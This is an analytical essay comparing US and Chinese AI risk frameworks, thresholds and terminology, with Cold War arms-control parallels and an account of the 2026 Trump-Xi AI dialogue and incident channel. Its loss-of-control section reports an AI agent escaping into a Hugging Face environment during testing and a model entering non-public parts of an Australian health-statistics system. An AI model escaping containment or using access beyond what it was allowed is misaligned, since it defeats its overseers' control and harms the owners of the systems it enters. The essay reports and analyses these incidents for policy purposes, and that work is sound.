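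A moderate score can hide large differences in meaning. Both countries' documents mention chemical weapons, for example. Biden's 2023 order called for assessing how much AI adds to what someone could already do with the internet. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, instead listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. An examiner who sees the danger as forbidden content will check that a model refuses to answer, while one who sees it as added ability will compare what people can do with and without the model. A model could pass one test and fail the other, which matters now that Washington and Beijing have promised to share testing methods.

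American and Chinese documents differ in a similar way on outside audits. American companies promised independent testing partly because they wanted someone else to check their work. Alibaba, in a white paper, describes a neutral auditor as an option for companies that can't do the evaluation themselves.

### Whose views the study compared

The American and Chinese passages in the sample come from different kinds of sources. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's order. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, while the Chinese state and the Communist Party supplied only 82. Some of the overlap between the American and Chinese passages is therefore between the White House and firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, which want to please regulators at home and customers abroad.

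Siddiqui and colleagues included companies because they help write policy and standards. That makes sense for China, where Alibaba and Huawei have contributed to official work on AI risk, but scoring government texts separately would have been useful. The researchers also did not calculate how often different readers would code a passage the same way, so another team might rate some categories a level higher or lower.

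The documents state aims or rules but don't show how well anyone followed them. The sample is also out of date, since Trump repealed Biden's order before the study came out, and China published its main list of AI risks five months after the researchers collected the documents.

### The risk lists in 2026

TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in 2024. It divided the risks into those inside AI systems, such as flawed algorithms, and those from their use. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and added wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, counted nearly thirty risks in Version 2.0, including political content, open models that criminals could retrain, and AI that escapes human control.

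TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on September 14, 2026, has a new appendix on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop at a speed or in directions that people cannot foresee and control. But the framework also calls AI innovation the "first priority".

The framework is not law, but Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is domestic. Officials released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later, and TC260 had drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of version 1.0. This makes the framework better evidence of official Chinese thinking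 than a speech to foreigners, though TC260 also publishes it in English.

The US federal government has no current list of AI risks as broad as China's. California's SB 53 is deliberately narrower and deals with catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

| Risk | China's framework | Federal texts under Trump | California's SB 53 |
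|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes, the main subject of the June 2026 order | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, in the 2025 Action Plan | Yes |
| AI that escapes human control | Yes | Not in the June 2026 order | Yes |
| Influence on public opinion | Yes, with a focus on political content | The Action Plan told officials to delete "misinformation" from federal risk guidance | No |
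| Lost jobs | Yes | Mostly as a matter of retraining | No |
| Open models | Yes | The Action Plan encourages them | No special rule |

Siddiqui and colleagues found in 2024 that American documents discussed loss of control far more than Chinese ones did. In 2026, China's official framework warned about self-improving AI, while Trump's June order covered only models that are good at hacking. American companies and states still write about loss of control, so the change is mostly in the federal government. A study of the same question can therefore give a different answer after one election.

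*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Swiss security policy center GCSP, gives the most optimistic account of agreement. It lists four concerns that recur across countries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of opinion, and AI that nobody can control. The article draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026), that report found complementary approaches to extreme AI risks in the United States, China, the European Union and several other countries.

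American and Chinese documents agree, at least in words, about the dangers of hacking and weapons. Both dangers could come from criminals or terrorists, whom neither government wants to help. On manipulation, however, the Chinese framework focuses on keeping public opinion under control, while Trump's officials worry more about government control of speech. GCSP lists loss of control among risks that "nobody disputes", then calls it the most debated of the four. It also says China's frameworks "require" companies to report serious incidents quickly, but the frameworks are guidance that companies may ignore.

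### Compute thresholds near 10²⁶ operations

Governments like compute thresholds because a company can estimate how much computation it will use before training begins, and a number means the same thing in every language. GCSP reports that several countries are settling on a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ operations. It cites South Korea's implementing decree, which combines this figure with criteria for a model's capability and social impact.

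GCSP also says that TC260's framework has a special tier for models near 10²⁶ operations, but this is doubtful. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the framework has five risk levels, based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. In July 2026 TC260 published a draft standard for grading AI applications, which China Briefing says also has five levels, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Neither account mentions operation counts.

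| Text | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 (repealed) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The company reports to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The developer has extra duties on "systemic" risk |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | The developer reports serious incidents, and the largest ones publish a safety plan |
| South Korea's decree, 2026 | About 10²⁶, with other conditions | The developer has extra safety duties |
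| Trump's order, June 2026 | None; classified tests of hacking ability | The company may give the government early access |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | 10²⁶, or very large size, or a place in the world's top ten | The company needs permission to export the technology |

The clearest Chinese use of 10²⁶ is in the export controls, which appeared three months after GCSP's article. The American texts use the figure for safety reporting, so the two governments could agree on the number without agreeing on any duty for developers.

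An agreed threshold might also affect one rival more than the other. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of 10²⁶ and a third of the EU's lower threshold, so the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025 would have fallen below all these limits on general-purpose models. Newer Chinese models are larger, but companies with less computing power have a strong reason to use less of it. The Chinese draft addresses this with the top-ten test, which covers a capable model however its developer trained it.

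### Safety, security and AGI in translation

English speakers usually say "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies, but the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. On the cover of Framework 3.0, *anquan* becomes "Safety" in the English title and part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The section on principles begins with a Chinese foreign-policy slogan about common and cooperative *anquan*, usually translated as "security" in that slogan, followed by a promise to give equal weight to development and *anquan*.

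An American who opens a Chinese "AI safety" document may expect to read about accidents but find rules on political content. For a Chinese regulator, a chatbot that insults the Party and one that leaks a weapon design are both problems of *anquan*, the word translated as "safety".

The choice between "safety" and "security" in English has also become political. JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and his government soon removed the word from the name of its AI testing institute. A Chinese official can use *anquan*, which covers both meanings, without taking a side, but an interpreter has to choose an English word. The two governments gave their 2026 dialogue on AI different names.

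"Security" is an easier term for the Trump administration to accept, but each government can use it to mean protection from the other. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes both governments putting AI safety and security higher on their agendas while trust between them fell. Each side acted on AI security concerns without cooperating with the other. American officials considered security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using the product.

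The usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which reads as "general-purpose AI". In English, "general-purpose AI" can describe existing systems, such as a chatbot that can write a poem and fix a program, while "AGI" usually means something that could replace most human thinking. A consultation draft by Tsinghua University and Alibaba combines the two ideas. It says that language models may be moving AI from specialized to general-purpose uses and that this marks a leap to "strong AI", and it gives *tongyong rengong zhineng* in brackets as another name for strong AI.

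In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can be translated as either AGI or general-purpose AI. The first translation makes the statement evidence that China's leaders joined the AGI race that year, while the second shows only that they had noticed ChatGPT. The ambiguity may also explain why scholars disagree about whether Beijing talks about AGI. The current Five-Year Plan mentions the term, yet Lu Chuanying writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept. In Lu's account, Americans treat AGI as a goal to reach by building ever better models, while China treats it as a general capability to spread through the economy. Some Chinese developers do want AGI in the American sense,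 but the term alone is poor evidence of the Chinese government's aims.

Experts have tried to address such misunderstandings directly in unofficial talks, held since 2019 between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that for their first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems", the two teams compared the definitions each government had already published rather than looking for shared ones. In February 2025 they moved on to AI risks, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the teams proposed 20 terms and that each side defined nine of them. This work is slow, but a vague shared definition might have hidden the differences the teams wanted to find.

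### Would both sides call it a loss of control?

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) includes an entry on "loss of control", or *shikong* (失控). Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the entry, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed one.

Xiao discusses an incident that is a good test for comparing Li's entry with California's law. During testing, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, helped to contain it. If nobody wanted the agent to go there and nobody was hurt, three definitions in Li's entry could apply, and two clauses in California's law are relevant.

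| Definition | What it requires | Does the incident count? |
|---|---|---|
| Li's proposal | The system does not pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee and stop it | Yes |
| China's Framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence lets AI gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | Probably not |
| A 2025 Chinese white paper on agents | The agent leaves its expected path, with unpredictable physical consequences | No |
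| SB 53, loss of control | Death or bodily injury | No |
| SB 53, deception | The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | Possibly |

American and Chinese experts would probably agree in conversation that the agent had got out of control, but officials applying their own country's documents might both decide that it had not, or at least that nobody had to report it. The definitions differ about as much within each country as between the two.

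Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for deciding whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances or equips the group and helps plan its operations, and "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, OpenAI had overall control of its agent but not effective control of the escape. This distinction is more precise than asking whether the AI was "under control", but it was designed for assigning blame and may be less useful for stopping an accident.

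The response may depend on which office receives the report. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes Chinese guidelines for AI emergencies that only briefly mention the risks of frontier models. An official using them might well treat the escape as an ordinary cyberattack.

China's Framework 2.0 also uses "loss of control" to describe terrorists learning from AI how to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans usually call that misuse, because the model is following the instructions of a person who intends harm. If Beijing told Washington that it had lost control of weapons knowledge in an AI system, an American official might start looking for a model acting on its own when the danger was a person who had learned how to build a weapon. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. It would be safer with a list of plain descriptions, such as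 "an agent has entered a computer network without permission", than with a shared term.

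## Negotiations between rivals, from the Cold War to the summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments announced a dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. By the American account, they also reached an understanding that people must take part in military decisions. Washington and Moscow made comparable agreements during the Cold War, and historians can now say which of those agreements changed the two governments' behavior.

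### Three Cold War agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Nikita Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link, known as the hotline. It used teletype machines rather than telephones because written messages are less likely to be misunderstood and give leaders time to think. An annex specified the cable route, a backup radio route and the equipment each side would supply. The link opened on August 30, 1963, ten weeks after the signing.

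Neither government gave up a weapon for the hotline, and nobody expected a teletype line to stop the arms race, which continued. But leaders did use it during crises. In the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson sent planes toward it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were for, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an American intervention.

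The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, and the negotiators argued for years about definitions. The Soviet side wanted "strategic" to cover any nuclear weapon that could hit Soviet territory, including those on American aircraft in Europe. The Americans wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range. The first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not define a "heavy" missile. The United States published its own definition, which the Soviet Union did not accept, and Soviet forces soon deployed a missile much larger than the Americans thought the agreement allowed.

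SALT II, signed in 1979, defined its terms so that each side could check the other's compliance. Satellites could photograph missile silos but could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so the negotiators agreed that if either side had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as having several. The US Senate never approved the treaty, yet both governments largely kept to its numerical limits until 1986, and the Soviet Union took launch tubes out of old submarines as it built new ones. The SALT limits changed conduct, but less than they might have, because they mainly restricted launchers and both sides added thousands of warheads to the launchers they had.

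The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did much worse. It bans germs and toxins that have no peaceful or protective justification, so whether a stock is legal depends on its owner's intentions. The negotiators set up no inspections, and a government had to take any complaint to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then secretly built a germ-weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted to the program only in 1992. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the convention did not change the conduct of either superpower.

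AI is like missiles in that satellites can show the size of its data centers, and like biological weapons in that they can't show what those facilities are used for. A limit on the size of data centers would therefore be much easier to check than a limit on their purpose. One weakness of the Cold War comparison is that the two superpowers owned the weapons they were negotiating over, while Washington would be negotiating over models that belong to private companies.

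### Declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 1, 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. The declaration imposed no obligations. The summit changed conduct through an agreement made on the second day, when a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that public bodies would help test new models before release. Britain's testing institute also grew out of the summit.

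Few of the later declarations had both countries' support.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul "Blueprint for Action" on military AI | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
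| A Coruña declaration on military AI | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

The American position changed between the Seoul and Paris summits because the United States had a new president. Trump had been in office for three weeks when JD Vance gave his Paris speech against heavy regulation. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, which about 60 other countries signed. Britain's reason was nearly the opposite of the American one. It objected that the statement was too vague about governance and did not address national security enough. A year later in New Delhi, the Trump administration signed a broad, voluntary text while one of its officials rejected any global governance of AI.

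The United States and China found it easiest to agree at the United Nations. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States then supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Both resolutions left out military uses, which each government feared most from the other.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Direct talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments began with a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva six months later. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, call the outcomes of these discussions "modest" in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

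The two delegations came to Geneva to discuss different problems. The Americans, whose leaders included Tarun Chhabra, later of Anthropic, said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks while Biden was president.

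In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and their governments published nearly identical versions of the statement. It is the most precise agreement on AI between the United States and China, because it covers a single decision and specifies who must make it.

There is little evidence that the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons changed either country's conduct. The Pentagon had adopted the same policy in 2022, and no Chinese leader is known to have wanted a machine to launch missiles. No inspector can check either side's command system. The statement did put China on record on a subject it had avoided, which would make a later reversal more awkward. It did not revive the separate nuclear arms talks with Washington that China had suspended in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

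### Experts outside government

Scientists and former officials can discuss subjects that governments avoid. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences and argued that missile defenses would only speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that view when he met President Johnson in 1967. Five years later his government signed a treaty limiting such defenses. Some historians give the scientists part of the credit, although the cost of the defenses and doubts about whether they worked also mattered.

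The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. China's official safety framework now warns of AI that improves itself, but that warning could have come from many sources.

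Companies have also copied one another's promises. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed a set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, although its government did not sign the ministers' statement there. That December, 17 Chinese companies adopted similar commitments at home. These are still only promises, but a company's safety staff can cite them to their managers.

Unofficial talks continued alongside the official ones in 2026. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion at Brookings that October on what the new government dialogue might do first. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, has suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

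Other supporters of the talks have a more competitive purpose. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can therefore want a dialogue because it is in a race. But Chinese officials will probably say less if they think the Americans have come to gather intelligence.

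### Beijing, May 2026

American and Chinese accounts of the Beijing summit of May 13–15 differed on whether it had dealt with AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm goods, beef, poultry and rare earths, but does not mention AI. Two days after the fact sheet's release, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

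The agreement was probably real even though the White House fact sheet did not mention it, because the ministry's spokesman was confirming what Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had already told reporters (Malay Mail, 2026). The White House may have left it out because the fact sheet was a list of benefits for American workers, farmers and manufacturers. AI safety was also an awkward subject that week, because the White House had just spent weeks drafting an order on AI testing that Trump was about to postpone.

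Beijing had reasons to want the talks besides any concern about AI's dangers. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi was trying to extend the trade truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. A friendly dialogue on AI fits those aims. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

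### Washington, September 2026

The first session took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). CCTV News reported that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the session. Diplomats and security officials had led the talks in Geneva two years earlier.

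An advantage of putting AI under the trade negotiators is that they meet often and their leaders want results, while the Geneva talks ended after one round. But it also means negotiating AI safety alongside soybeans and chips, so either side could demand a trade concession in return for cooperation on safety, or walk out of both sets of talks over a tariff.

Xi then paid his state visit to Washington, and on September 25 and 26 the two governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost the same, sentence by sentence, except for the name of the technology. The American version announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, item 7 of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue"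 and a channel for "AI incidents".

Trump dislikes the term "AI" and calls it "super intelligence" instead. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said the U.S. and China had agreed to use his term. The Chinese government's own text never uses it, so either Beijing agreed and then ignored the agreement, or the White House overstated what Xi had accepted.

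The disagreement over the name could cause real trouble. An official who took "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, as AI far beyond human ability, might conclude that an ordinary model breaking into a hospital's computers was not an "SI incident" and need not be reported. But the two governments' sentences are nearly identical, so their negotiators had evidently agreed on what the dialogue and channel were for, and each side then used the name its leader preferred. Diplomatic texts usually have the opposite problem, in which the parties agree on the words but not on what they mean.

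The two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough. It quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts was meant to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

### Shenzhen, November 2026

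On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to use the next meeting to exchange testing methods and ways of keeping people in control of the models.

Trump and Xi held hands and hugged briefly when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Since nobody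 has defined the guardrails, and they must not amount to strong regulation, they do not yet rule anything out.

The report of the understanding on military decisions comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's quotations from him include three versions of it.

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
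- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These versions would have very different effects. Suppose a general orders an attack on an enemy's air defenses and sends a hundred drones that pick their own targets. The attack satisfies the third version because a human launched it, but it breaks the first because the drones decide whom to strike. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether the strikes count as separate actions. The United States could accept the third version without changing its rules on autonomous weapons, and China could probably do the same.

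China's account is shorter. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not report that the two leaders agreed to this, and it does not mention military decisions, guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

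| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| An AI dialogue (May) | Bessent mentioned it, but the White House's list of results did not | The foreign ministry announced it |
| Name of the technology (September) | "Super intelligence", by mutual agreement | "AI" |
| Next exchange (September) | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
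| Testing before release (November) | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Not in the published summaries |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Agreed, without a definition | Not mentioned |
| Human control (November) | Humans take part in military decisions | AI stays under human control |

The incident channel is the only item that both governments described in the same way, though they used different names for it. The military understanding is less well documented than the nuclear statement of 2024, which both governments published. Xi may well have agreed with Trump in conversation, since the idea is close to what China already says. But Washington would have no Chinese text to cite if a Chinese drone attacked someone without human approval.

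### The November round and the incident channel

Neither government appears to have announced that the promised November exchange took place. On November 17 it still had no separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the September texts do not specify who must attend. It is therefore unclear whether the exchange took place or whether either side broke its promise.

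There is also no public evidence that the incident channel is working. EconoTimes found no statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what a government should do after receiving a warning. By December 5, 71 days had passed since the White House announced the channel, as long as the 1963 hotline took to go from signature to operation. The comparison is a little unfair, because American and Soviet negotiators had settled the technical details before they signed, but it suggests that working out such details is feasible.

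One recent incident shows what the two governments would have to decide. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the system had belonged to China's health ministry, Chinese security officials would have seen an intrusion from an American company that also works for the Pentagon, and they might reasonably have taken it for espionage. A quick message could have calmed them if they had believed it.

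Christopher LaRoche similarly argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which EconoTimes cites, that without shared criteria for giving notice and a shared idea of how to respond, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack. The channel also depends on companies. OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion and tell Washington before Washington could tell anyone else. A spy agency that had deliberately used a model to attack could also use the channel to claim the attack was an accident.

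A communication channel helps only if both sides are willing to use it. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defense ministries since 2008, but when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused a request from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, to speak to his counterpart. Unlike Soviet leaders, who treated the hotline as a tool for emergencies, Chinese leaders have often withheld contact when they object to the other side's behavior, so a channel to China is least reliable during a crisis, when both countries most need it.

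### Rival moves in the same months

Both governments kept trying to strengthen their positions during the talks. Washington's rule against renting advanced computing power to Chinese companies took effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. China had drafted its own controls on exports of AI technology in October, three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington. An editorial in China Daily, a state newspaper, complained that the United States promoted cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Beijing's recent announcement of its own export restrictions weakened that argument.

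Each country was also building a group of partners without the other. In July 2025, three days after Trump published an action plan that promised American dominance in AI, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as open to every country and stress help for developing countries, which want computing power and training more than rules for frontier models.

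The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the first to join, and the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026. The founding declaration is not binding and deals with supply chains rather than safety. The members promise to reduce their dependence on suppliers that might coerce them, by which they mean China.

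Both groups predate the Beijing summit, so neither was a response to the 2026 talks, but they may still make a joint agreement harder to reach. A government that can write standards with its allies has less need to bargain with its rival, and any rules from the Shanghai group or Pax Silica will not bind the rival that stayed out. The groups also give smaller countries a reason to avoid choosing sides. South Korea, for example, joined the American group while continuing to sell memory chips to China.

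Rivals can agree on how to avoid an accident without agreeing to slow down, so the rival moves do not prove that the talks were insincere. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they opened the hotline, and Washington was fitting missiles with multiple warheads while it negotiated SALT. Bessent made the same distinction in November, when he said in one interview that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

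### Do the talks build habits, or are they cheap?

People who value the talks expect small agreements to lead to larger ones. The hotline is their best example. In 1971 the two superpowers agreed to upgrade it and to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and in 1987 they added centers for exchanging notices about missile launches. Later negotiators also built on SALT's counting rules, and officials who had spent years on definitions knew which ones they could verify. The START treaty of 1991 cut the two arsenals instead of only capping them.

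AI diplomacy has not built up in this way. The Geneva talks had no successor for two years, and the trade negotiators who took over the subject in 2026 called their own session the first. By then the Americans who had led the 2024 talks were out of government, and Trump's officials had changed the name of the technology. Negotiators need to stay in their jobs to form habits, and the next change of president could interrupt the dialogue again.

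On the skeptical view, governments can hold these talks without changing anything. Most of the record from 2026 fits this view. As far as anyone has reported, neither country delayed a model, shared a dangerous test result, moved a weapon or relaxed an export limit because of the AI agreements. Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies four days after Xi's visit, but the coming midterm elections explain that better than the visit does. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes the leaders taking nearly opposite positions on the day they met in Shenzhen.

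Governments refuse to sign some declarations even when the texts are not binding. China declined to sign the Seoul statement, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris one, and both China and the United States stayed out of the military declaration in A Coruña. Governments evidently expect that a rival, a court, an ally or their own voters will hold a signature against them later. The texts they do sign are therefore slightly informative, and Beijing's silence about the military understanding in Shenzhen is more worrying than it would otherwise be.

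The skeptics are mostly right about how states have behaved so far. The agreements of 2026 have not slowed the development of AI, and nothing in them was designed to. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, racing becomes safer when each side can quickly see that the other has stopped, which an incident channel does not show. Through the channel, a government learns that something has gone wrong, which may prevent a war over an accident but does not change the reasons for racing.

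The channel, like the hotline, should be judged by whether it works in a crisis, not by whether it restrains the race. The two governments could improve the odds that it will work with a few small steps. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the offices that will answer, publish a few examples of incidents that each side must report, and announce that operators have exchanged a test message. None of these steps would weaken either country's position in AI. If the two governments can't manage them, it will be hard to believe that the dialogue is leading toward anything that requires larger concessions.
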